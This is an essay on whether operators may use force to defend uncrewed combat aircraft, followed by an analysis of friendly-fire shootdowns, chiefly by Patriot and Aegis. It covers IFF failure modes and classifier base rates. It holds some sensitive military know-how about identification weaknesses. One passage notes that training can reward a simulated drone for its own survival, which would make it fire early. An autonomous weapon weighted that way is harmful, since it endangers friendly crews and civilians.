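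The conclusion matters most in peacetime. If an unknown missile battery tracks a piloted aircraft, Klein wrote, the crew may attack the battery before it fires, because the tracking shows hostile intent. If they first learn of the battery when it fires a missile, they may attack it because the launch is a hostile act. The operator of an uncrewed aircraft could not attack in self-defence in either case.

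Klein allowed two exceptions. If an aircraft's abilities are important to the whole country, leaders can designate it a national asset and defend it under the nation's right of self-defence. He had in mind a future aircraft that could carry out attacks and collect radio signals for long periods in any weather. A commander can also list an aircraft as mission-essential equipment in the supplemental rules for a particular operation, which allows the aircraft to protect itself and friendly forces to defend it. Klein recommended the second designation for all armed drones until industry could build them in large numbers.

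That advice does not fit CCAs well. The US Air Force plans to buy them in large numbers, so by Klein's reasoning their automatic protection should eventually lapse. But a single CCA can be essential to a mission, for instance if it carries the only radar covering a gap in a city's defences. A commander could designate that aircraft for that mission without designating the whole fleet.

Klein's argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to, because people nearby may be in danger even when nobody is aboard. Suppose a CCA flies 20 kilometres ahead of an F-22, and a missile battery with a range of 100 kilometres illuminates the CCA. The battery can probably reach the F-22 as well. If the facts suggest that it is about to fire on the formation, the operator can attack it to protect the F-22's pilot, who belongs to the American forces in the vicinity. This would be ordinary defence of a person.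 Klein's argument rules out force only when the drone is alone, or when whatever threatens it cannot threaten anyone else.

His reading of "self" is also questionable. The 2000 edition of the Standing Rules, which Trumbull quotes, defined unit self-defence as defending a "US force element, including individual personnel thereof". The word "including" suggests that a force element is more than the people in it. Klein's own notes quote a definition of a hostile act that covers attacks on US forces and, in certain circumstances, on the property of American citizens. But the drafters of these passages probably had crewed ships and aircraft in mind, so the wording is weak evidence about those with nobody aboard.

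One argument for Klein's reading is that it avoids a result few people would want. The Standing Rules make unit self-defence an obligation as well as a right. If a drone counted fully as part of the unit, its commander might have a duty to kill a radar crew to save a machine that the Air Force bought knowing it could be lost.

Klein's exceptions weaken the idea that the absence of people aboard settles the question. When an aircraft is designated mission-essential, people may use force to protect it even though nobody is aboard, because someone with authority has given permission. His conclusion therefore works better as a default (no force to save an empty aircraft unless a commander has authorised it) than as a claim about what self-defence means.

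### Where the authority to defend a unit comes from

Whether that default is right depends partly on the legal source of unit self-defence, which lawyers dispute. In *Unit Self-Defence*, Henderson and Cavanagh, two Australian air force officers, argue that unit self-defence is a term in rules of engagement, not a separate legal right. They say the term combines a state's right to defend itself, which the state delegates to its commanders within limits; the ordinary right under criminal law to protect oneself and others; and an order to use force in certain circumstances.

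The criminal-law right to protect people does not cover a lone drone, because no person is in danger. But a government can delegate or withhold authority to protect its aircraft, whether or not anyone is aboard, and can order its officers to use that authority. In the comments below the essay, Henderson asked a reader whether the reader's research covered using force to defend the drone itself. The reader said it did not and asked for Henderson's thoughts, but the published exchange does not settle the question.

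Trumbull, a State Department lawyer writing in a private capacity, disagrees that unit self-defence is merely delegated. He argues that it belongs to customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do because they believe the law permits or requires it. States must report any use of national self-defence to the UN Security Council, and he thinks it makes little sense to treat every soldier's response to an attack as national self-defence. The 2000 Standing Rules also describe the two rights as separate.

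Some of Trumbull's evidence concerns people rather than equipment. He cites the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. It excuses a person who reasonably defends himself or someone else against imminent and unlawful force. That provision seems to favour Klein, but in war crimes cases the same article also covers the defence of property essential to a military mission, which is close to Klein's exception for mission-essential equipment. The United States has not joined the treaty, and an excuse in a criminal trial is not the same as permission to fire. Custom also depends on what states have done, and they have had few occasions to decide whether to kill someone to save an empty aircraft.

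In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn (2016), then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argues that service members on a military operation use force as agents of the state, not in a personal capacity. He thinks the phrase "inherent right", which the Standing Rules borrow from the UN Charter, has misled many of them into believing that a natural right to protect themselves overrides their orders.

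If Corn is right, the absence of a pilot aboard does not remove the authority to fire, because that authority never came from the pilot's personal right to live. But Corn also wants to base the military's defensive rules on the domestic and human rights law that governs the use of force by state officials. That law makes it hard to justify killing a person just to save equipment, so a drone operator who followed it might hold fire in most of the cases where Klein would require the operator to do so.

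Delegated authority is the most useful of these accounts for uncrewed aircraft. It explains why a commander's designation can make a difference, and it means the operator can look for an answer in the mission orders. It also avoids having to explain how a machine could have a right. The CCA has no such right, and the question is whether the people responsible for it have permission to use force to protect it. Planners should write that permission down before take-off, because the public paragraph of the Standing Rules does not clearly give or refuse it.

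### When one state attacks another's drone

International law limits what those orders may authorize, because a government cannot delegate authority it does not have. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, examined that limit in *Life, Liberty, and Property* (Stamper, 2021). The UN Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defence against an "armed attack". States have often cited damage to property when claiming this right, but Stamper found that in each case the attacker had also entered the state's territory or endangered its people. Shooting down a drone over the open sea destroys property without doing either.

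The best-known case arose in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth about $176 million. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump considered air strikes and called them off. He said it had made "a big, big difference" that no pilot was aboard. Yet the United States listed the shootdown as one of a series of armed attacks when it justified its killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani to the Security Council in January 2020.

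Stamper's evidence suggests that American officers also treat an uncrewed aircraft differently from a piloted one in practice. In one war game, every team approved strikes on the attacking state after the loss of an aircraft and its pilot, but no team did when the attacker destroyed only a drone.

Other governments have not generally accepted the American legal position. Britain called for de-escalation after the Global Hawk incident without saying whether strikes would be lawful, and a UN human rights investigator said it was questionable to call the incident an armed attack. Part of the disagreement predates drones and concerns what counts as an armed attack. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force qualify, but the United States recognises no such threshold.

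Stamper argues that destroying a military drone can be an armed attack, since it is a sovereign aircraft of the state that owns it. But she would limit the response by applying the other conditions on self-defence, which require the state to know who attacked, act without undue delay, and have no reasonable peaceful alternative. The case for force is strongest when losing the drone would cause the mission to fail or expose secret equipment. Her conclusion is close to Klein's exceptions, though her reasoning differs.

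She is more permissive about force used on the spot. If a missile is flying towards a drone, she thinks the drone's defensive weapons should be able to destroy it. This is unlikely to be disproportionate or to start a war, and it may harm nobody. She would have the operator give a warning first when there is time. But she is wary of using force against a threat that has not yet materialised, because the loss of one drone is seldom irreparable harm.

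In the case of Lin's radar, this would usually mean not firing. A radar lock on a lone drone may come before a launch, but it may also be routine tracking or an attempt to frighten the operator. The operator can usually turn the drone away or jam the radar, and a mistake could kill the radar's crew. If the battery has already launched a missile, there is a strong case for destroying the missile, but attacking the battery needs a further reason, such as evidence that it is about to fire again.

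If states never use force to protect their drones, however, the drones become tempting targets. Stamper lists three other incidents involving American uncrewed craft. Iranian jets fired at a Predator in 2012 and missed, China seized an underwater drone in 2016 and later returned it, and an Iranian missile missed a Reaper by about a kilometre in 2019. She expects opponents to keep testing the limits if they believe nobody will respond with force. This is a good reason for a government not to promise publicly never to defend an empty aircraft, but it does not show that an individual operator should fire to deter an opponent.

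### The Black Sea collision of March 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to US European Command, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one of them struck its propeller. The operators then had to bring the drone down in the sea. The Pentagon said the encounter lasted 30 to 40 minutes.

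Russia denied any contact and said the Reaper had entered an area that Russia had closed because of the war in Ukraine, then lost control in a sharp manoeuvre. Video the Pentagon released two days later showed a fighter releasing fuel as it passed very close to the drone, and then a bent propeller blade. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the aggressive flying was intentional but he was not yet sure whether the collision was. The United States protested and kept flying in the region, but did not retaliate with force.

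Suppose the drone had been a CCA carrying air-to-air missiles, and its operator had asked for permission to shoot. Since the United States was not at war with Russia, the operator would have needed to claim self-defence. Klein's argument would have ruled that out because nobody was aboard. On Henderson and Cavanagh's account, the answer would have depended on what the American government had authorised.

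Stamper's conditions would have made a shot hard to justify at any point. Before the collision, the operator could not have known it was coming, and there was time to warn the fighters, protest to Moscow or turn for home. After it, the harm was done, and a missile would have looked like revenge unless the fighters were setting up another attack. It would also have killed a Russian pilot when both governments were trying to avoid a direct war.

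The American restraint does not necessarily support Klein, because the United States might have responded the same way if a crew had been aboard. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan. The EP-3 had 24 people aboard and had to make an emergency landing in China, but the United States still handled the matter through diplomacy. Major powers seldom respond with force to dangerous flying or collisions of uncertain intent, whether or not anyone is aboard.

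The theories would have led to different results if a Su-27 had fired a missile. The crew of a piloted aircraft could then have shot back at the fighter in self-defence. Under Klein's default, the operator of a lone CCA could not have fired. Under delegated authority, the operator could have fired if the orders for the flight allowed it, and those orders most need to cover this situation.

### How war changes the question

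Most of this difficulty disappears in an armed conflict, because forces may attack enemy combatants and military equipment without waiting for a threat. Trumbull notes that unit self-defence therefore matters less in wartime than in peacetime. If the radar in Lin's example belongs to an enemy's air defences, it is a lawful target whether it is illuminating the drone, searching another part of the sky or switched off. Like a bomber crew, the drone's operator does not need a right of self-defence to attack it.

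Even when nobody is aboard the aircraft, the operator has to follow the law of armed conflict, which protects civilians and forbids attacks that would cause them excessive harm. The operator also has to follow any limits the rules of engagement set on which targets can be attacked.

Self-defence also matters during a war when the threat does not come from a known enemy. A neutral country's warship may lock its radar onto a CCA that strays too close, or armed civilians may fire at it. The attacker may even be on the CCA's own side. An operator who treats every radar lock in a war zone as an enemy act could bring a neutral country into the war or kill allies.

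Wartime rules of engagement also show how militaries weigh equipment against lives. Stamper notes that they generally allow deadly force to protect property only when a commander has specified the property or considers it essential to the mission. She reasons that peacetime rules should be at least as cautious, since a shot in peacetime may start a war.

### Arkin's case for holding fire

The absence of a crew may be an advantage as well as a legal problem. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that armed robots need not have self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all". A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is an enemy may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot that waits risks only the loss of a machine, so Arkin sees no need for it to shoot before identifying the target.

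Klein drew a similar lesson about altitude. During the 1999 Kosovo war, rules of engagement kept aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect their crews, which often made it hard to identify targets. In one attack, pilots bombed what they took for a column of troops and killed many refugees. Klein thought uncrewed aircraft with equally good sensors should generally fly lower, where they are easier to hit but can identify targets more reliably.

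A small calculation shows how much Arkin's point could matter. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, *L* the loss if it is hostile and nobody shoots, and *W* the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft. Shooting does less expected harm than waiting only when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, that is, when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

Suppose a defender that waits is always shot down if the contact is hostile. If the defender has a crew and its loss would be as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft, the threshold for firing is a 50% probability that the contact is hostile. If the defender is a drone whose loss would be one-twentieth as bad, the threshold rises to about 95%. Real rules of engagement should require more certainty than 50% even for a crewed aircraft, but a drone should still hold fire in many cases where a pilot might reasonably shoot.

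A CCA that protects people cannot hold fire as freely as one that flies alone. If losing the drone would create a 30% chance of losing the piloted fighter behind it, *L* rises from 0.05 to 0.35 of a crewed aircraft, and the threshold for firing falls to about 74%. Arkin's argument therefore applies best to the lone drone in Lin's example, which is also the case in which Klein would forbid the shot.

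A machine can be quick to shoot even though it has no fear. Engineers and commanders decide how much weight its software gives to its own survival, and an air force that is short of aircraft may set it to shoot early. Training can have the same effect by accident if it rewards a simulated aircraft for surviving and barely penalises it for mistakes.

Holding fire when unsure also requires accurate confidence estimates. Suppose a classifier rates each contact in a group as 96% likely to be hostile, but only 80% of them are. The ratings would clear the 95% threshold, and the drone would shoot when it should have waited. Arkin himself lists the ability to tell combatants from others among the "daunting problems" that researchers still have to solve, so his argument is about what future robots might achieve.

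The argument also supports leaving the cockpit empty more clearly than it supports autonomy. A Reaper's pilot sits safely on the ground and can hold fire for the same reason that Arkin's robot can. Arkin replies in part that software can be free of anger and combine information from many sensors faster than people can. He also cites reported abuses involving Predators and Reapers, which human operators controlled. If those reports are right, physical safety alone does not make people careful, but the reports do not show that software would do better.

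An opponent who learns that a drone will not shoot until identification is almost certain can hide their identity until they are close enough to attack. A commander may still prefer losing some drones this way to shooting down an airliner, but the losses will add up. One compromise is to let the drone evade and jam while identification is still uncertain, but require much stronger evidence before anyone fires.

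### What the Pentagon exempts from senior review

A weapon that protects a drone may have to react within seconds, which creates pressure to let it choose its own targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 exempts some operator-supervised weapons for local defence from senior review. The 2012 version limited that exemption to systems that protected "manned" installations and platforms, so a weapon that selected and engaged targets to protect an empty aircraft did not qualify.

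The 2023 version does cover uncrewed vehicles. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment, to defend "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" on operational deployment. The directive does not define "vehicles", but the word almost certainly includes aircraft, since "unmanned aerial vehicle" is a standard military term. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this subtle addition had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

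As written, the directive's exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed platforms. A system that protects a crewed ship or aircraft qualifies only if it provides local defence against attacks that are massed or leave very little time to react. The clause on uncrewed vehicles has neither condition. The drafters may have assumed these conditions applied to both, but the directive's flow chart makes the same distinction.

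Neither version explains whether "materiel targets" include equipment with people inside. An incoming missile is plainly equipment. A radar or a fighter is too, but people usually operate it, and destroying it may kill them. The 2012 version explicitly barred supervised defensive systems from selecting humans as targets, but it did not address this case. A cautious reading would limit the exemption to missiles and drones, while a broad one would let a supervised CCA use a weapon that had never gone through senior review to shoot down a piloted fighter that attacked it.

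This uncertainty matters in practice because both American CCA types have fired the AIM-120. A CCA that fired one in self-defence would most likely be shooting at the fighter that attacked it, which would usually have a pilot.

Exemption from senior review does not authorize a weapon to fire. The weapon still has to pass legal review and testing, and the Pentagon has to document why it qualifies for the exemption before development and again before it enters service. As long as the Air Force keeps its promise that a human will decide every weapon release, a CCA cannot fire in its own defence without a human decision, however senior officials read the directive.

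The exemption also depends on supervision, which is impossible if jamming has cut the data link. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure the weapons would not pick new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 text does not repeat this requirement, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies the same limit.

The directive is less strict about jamming, since it exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment and does not require an operator to supervise them. If a fire-control radar illuminates a CCA that has lost its link, the aircraft can turn away and, if its orders allow, jam the radar, but under current American policy it cannot decide to destroy the radar.

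## How friendly aircraft are mistaken for enemies

Air-defence crews, and pilots fighting at long range, usually see the aircraft they fire on only as a track on a screen, which does not show whose aircraft it is. People and software identify the aircraft by combining its reply to an IFF signal, the position reports that friendly aircraft share, its radar and infrared signature, the way it flies, and whether it is on a route that friendly aircraft use. Each of these can fail, and in the best-documented shoot-downs several failed together.

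### How a crew identifies a track

An aircraft answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal automatically, through a radio called a transponder. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of an inquiry into a friendly-fire loss, describes two of the system's modes. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq in 2003. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a transponder needs the right secret key to answer correctly. American and NATO forces have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5.

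Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can identify friends but not enemies. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need both the equipment and the key to fake one. Getting no reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is an enemy. Its transponder may have broken, lost power or carried the wrong key. The crew may have switched it off to avoid detection, or the aircraft's body may block the antenna during a turn. The fault may also lie with the side that sent the signal. Airliners cannot answer encrypted military signals.

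Friendly aircraft also broadcast their position and identity over data links such as Link 16, a radio network that American and allied forces share. Software matches each report to a radar track and labels that track friendly. It can label the wrong aircraft if the report arrives late, since a jet at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds. If two radars measure slightly different positions for one aircraft, it may appear as two tracks, one friendly and one unknown. If the link drops, the label may disappear or go out of date.

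An aircraft's signature can reveal its type. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine leave a faint pattern in the radar echo, and an infrared camera may show the shape of the airframe and the heat of its exhaust. Software compares these with a library of known aircraft. The method works only from some angles and distances, and only if the library includes that type of aircraft. Even a correct match doesn't show who owns the aircraft, and opposing air forces sometimes fly the same type. Iran, for instance, bought F-14, F-4 and F-5 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution.

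Flight behaviour helps identification most when the threat is a missile, because missiles fly differently from aircraft for most of their journey. The American Patriot air-defence system classifies tracks partly by their flight profile (speed, height and path). But a friendly aircraft returning to its base descends towards the forces defending it, and an attacking missile may do the same.

Planners can reduce this danger by assigning routes, altitudes and speeds to returning aircraft. A crew that sees an unknown track on an assigned route at the assigned speed has a reason to hold fire. The method fails when a damaged aircraft takes a shortcut, when a battery never receives the current plan, or when an enemy learns the route and follows it.

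### Why half the alarms can be false

When almost every aircraft in the sky is friendly, even an accurate classifier will be wrong about many of those it flags as hostile. Suppose a radar network follows 1,000 tracks, of which 990 are friendly and 10 are hostile. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the friendly tracks and correctly flags 95% of the hostile ones. On average it flags 9.9 friendly tracks and 9.5 hostile ones, so an operator who fired at every flagged track would shoot at slightly more friends than enemies.

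If *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, *d* the share of enemies that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of friends that it wrongly flags, then

probability that a flagged track is hostile = *d* × *h* / (*d* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)).

Catching more enemies barely raises the share of flagged tracks that are hostile. If the classifier caught all ten, that share would rise only to 50%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 91%, still below the 95% certainty that a lone drone needed before firing in the earlier example.

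The share of alarms that are correct depends on the mix of traffic as well as the classifier. If 500 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, the same software would flag 475 enemies and 5 friends, and 99% of its alarms would be right. A setting that works well against a mass attack can therefore be dangerous when few aircraft are hostile.

An unanswered IFF signal is also little proof that an aircraft is an enemy. If 2% of the 990 friends fail to reply and no enemy replies, about 20 friends and 10 enemies are silent, so a silent aircraft is about twice as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

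A second check can help a great deal. If another classifier has the same error rates and the operator treats a track as hostile only when both flag it, about 99% of the tracks flagged by both would be hostile, but the operator would miss one enemy in ten. This calculation assumes that the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. But a missing radio can leave a crew with neither IFF codes nor position reports, and two classifiers trained on the same data may both mistake the same friendly aircraft for a missile.

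In real operations, friendly aircraft can outnumber enemy targets by far more than in the example. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat in Iraq in 2003, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was even lower. Yet two of the eleven targets the batteries engaged, or 18%, were friendly.

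### The British Tornado, March 2003

A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down RAF Tornado ZG710 at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT), killing both crew members instantly. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, and had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base when the missile struck at about 18,000 feet.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system detected the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no answer. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide whether to do so.

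The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem, and the navigator checked his switches at the proper times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedure for returning with a failed transponder only if they knew that theirs had failed.

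The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", here meaning cut off from other units. The crew therefore could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the board thought the poor communications might have contributed to that. It counted the missing codes as a factor in the accident, though a power failure in the Tornado might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

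Patriot's software used broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles because engineers had based them on the many types in service around the world. The board thought much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have been better. The crew's training made the problem worse because it taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

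The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return. Those procedures had been written without considering where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed. The board concluded that the aircraft might have taken a different route if these had been considered.

US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately. Its board found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, but Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

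The two accounts agree on the facts but differ in emphasis, and the British one is more useful for preventing another loss. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, as the RAF board accepted. But some transponders will always fail, and a battery that treats a missing reply as confirmation of an attack will eventually shoot at one of those aircraft. The American finding refers to what the crew "perceived", and their belief that they were under attack rested almost entirely on a symbol that the software had produced. The self-defence rule did not protect the Tornado against an error in that symbol.

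The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority test every aircraft's IFF after take-off and require a positive response. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way in which the Tornado's system could fail. With these measures, crews would have evidence that their transponder was working instead of having to assume it.

### The American F/A-18C, April 2003

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that two PAC-3 missiles hit the aircraft. The PAC-3 destroys its target by striking it, whereas the older PAC-2, the type that brought down the Tornado, explodes near its target.

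Much less has been published about the loss of the Hornet. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its published summary describes the war's three Patriot friendly-fire incidents together, including one in which an American F-16 fired on a battery. The summary indicates that the Patriot system classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the Hornet must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not specify how long the Patriot crew had to decide in the Hornet incident, or whether a person or the software launched the missiles.

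Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that Patriot batteries close together might have picked up one another's radar signals. The computers could then have created false targets and matched them with real aircraft nearby. This hypothesis would explain how a jet came to look like a ballistic missile, but no published official finding confirms it.

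In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, since Iraq's air force had stayed on the ground and any aircraft over Iraq was almost certainly American or British. But in both cases the system had classified the aircraft as missiles, so a rule against firing at aircraft would not have stopped a crew that believed the screen. Coyle's point is more useful to the engineers who set the classification criteria, because they could have required stronger evidence before the software labelled anything as a missile when nearly all aircraft in the area were friendly.

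### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. It confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, considered the ninth probable, and found that no Iraqi missile had caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The system criticized below was therefore also protecting people, and a change that slowed crews' response to real missiles could have led to deaths.

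The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing the system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, so that they would not depend on a transponder alone.

It also found that commanders overestimated how well their air-defence systems shared information. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the communications and software to combine their tracks reliably. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters.

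The board's third criticism was that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but thought it poorly suited to a war with some 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. SpaceNews quoted Coyle as agreeing that operators had too much confidence in the system's choice of targets. He thought they could play a larger part in the decision without slowing it much.

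A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado, so more human control would not have been enough to save it. The crew had no independent information to check the software against. A manager at Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times that two operators confirm targets together in battle and that both have the same display. The second operator may notice if the first presses the wrong button, but neither can tell from the display alone when it is wrong. To correct the software, operators need another source of information, such as a voice link to a radar aircraft that has followed the detected aircraft since its take-off.

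### The Super Hornet over the Red Sea, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024. (It was still 21 December in Greenwich time, the date some accounts give.) Both crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later the ship fired at another Super Hornet, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as about 100 feet.

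The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had launched its first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen a few hours earlier. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The crew mistook a Super Hornet, which was working as a tanker and approaching the carrier, for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot first assumed the cruiser's missile was chasing a Houthi weapon, then saw it turn towards his aircraft.

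Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page Navy investigation that traced the mistake to a rapid series of errors after weeks of equipment trouble. The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently, sometimes showing old data or failing to match replies with tracks. The ship's Link 16 connection had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. They could easily have attributed a missing friendly label to the jet rather than to a fault in their own ship's equipment.

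Other sources of information were weaker than usual. The Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed and restored full coverage only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems. The ship had spent just seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had not helped plan that night's strike, so they knew less about which aircraft to expect and when.

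The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) records one such call as "Stop shooting at us".

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. They found that he understood the situation poorly and that his team could not help him regain a clear picture of it. The U.S. Navy summarised the causes as too little training with the carrier group, poor cohesion within it, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where people did not press their doubts firmly enough. The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors* adds that investigators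 found people relied too much on technology instead of judgement.

According to The Aviationist, the investigation found that no mechanical failure contributed to the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the fuller descriptions of the IFF and Link 16 failures, unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software. A senior Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships with the Aegis combat system, which combines sensor data and controls weapons. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software.

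Automation therefore played a proven but limited part. Faulty software and data links kept the crew from getting evidence that the jets were friendly. The investigators did not find that Aegis fired by itself, and they treated the shot as the captain's decision.

### The three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

At 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to mistaken fire from Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), Congressional Research Service data published in September also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

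It is less certain who fired. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the jets. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* says the visible damage to one aircraft was consistent with a missile from behind, but that neither Central Command nor Kuwait had confirmed which weapon was responsible. No official finding published since then explains why the identification failed.

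Kuwaiti forces had good reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Nobody has publicly established whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. A former US fighter pilot said that a silent transponder would not have justified an attack, since the jets also had to show hostile intent. He also said that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. That makes the F/A-18 explanation puzzling if the pilot was close enough to see the jets, but much less so if he fired from a distance at radar tracks.

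Some commentators suspected that automation caused the losses. In New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), an editor described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and presented the losses as a warning about AI weapons. The article contains no evidence that software selected the targets or launched the missiles, and its author accepts that the public may never learn whether software or people were at fault. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, a pilot in a cockpit decided to shoot. The incident is good evidence that experienced air forces still misidentify each other's aircraft, but it does not show that automation caused this mistake.

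A more recent case may be the US F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, whose pilot survived. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. F-16 Downed Near Strait Of Hormuz Was Apparently Hit* (2026) relays a report in Air & Space Forces Magazine that preliminary American findings suggest another US fighter hit it. According to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, Iran's military also blamed an American F-16, but Central Command has confirmed only that the cause is under investigation.

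### When an autonomous aircraft misidentifies a piloted one

Under current US Air Force policy, a CCA that labels a friendly fighter as hostile may not shoot it down without a human decision. But the operator may be in much the same position as the Tornado's attackers. If the operator sees only the CCA's conclusion, human approval adds little protection. The display should also show the evidence behind the label: whether the aircraft failed an IFF check or nobody has checked it, how old its last position report is, and which other sensors have detected it.

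Hundreds of aircraft that run the same software share its weaknesses. One pilot may misread a radar picture that another reads correctly, but identical programs are likely to make the same mistake when they receive similar data, so two CCAs that both classify a contact as hostile may provide little more evidence than one. A group of CCAs also examines many more tracks than a single fighter can. If a classifier mistakes a friend for an enemy once in a million observations, three million observations will produce three such mistakes on average.

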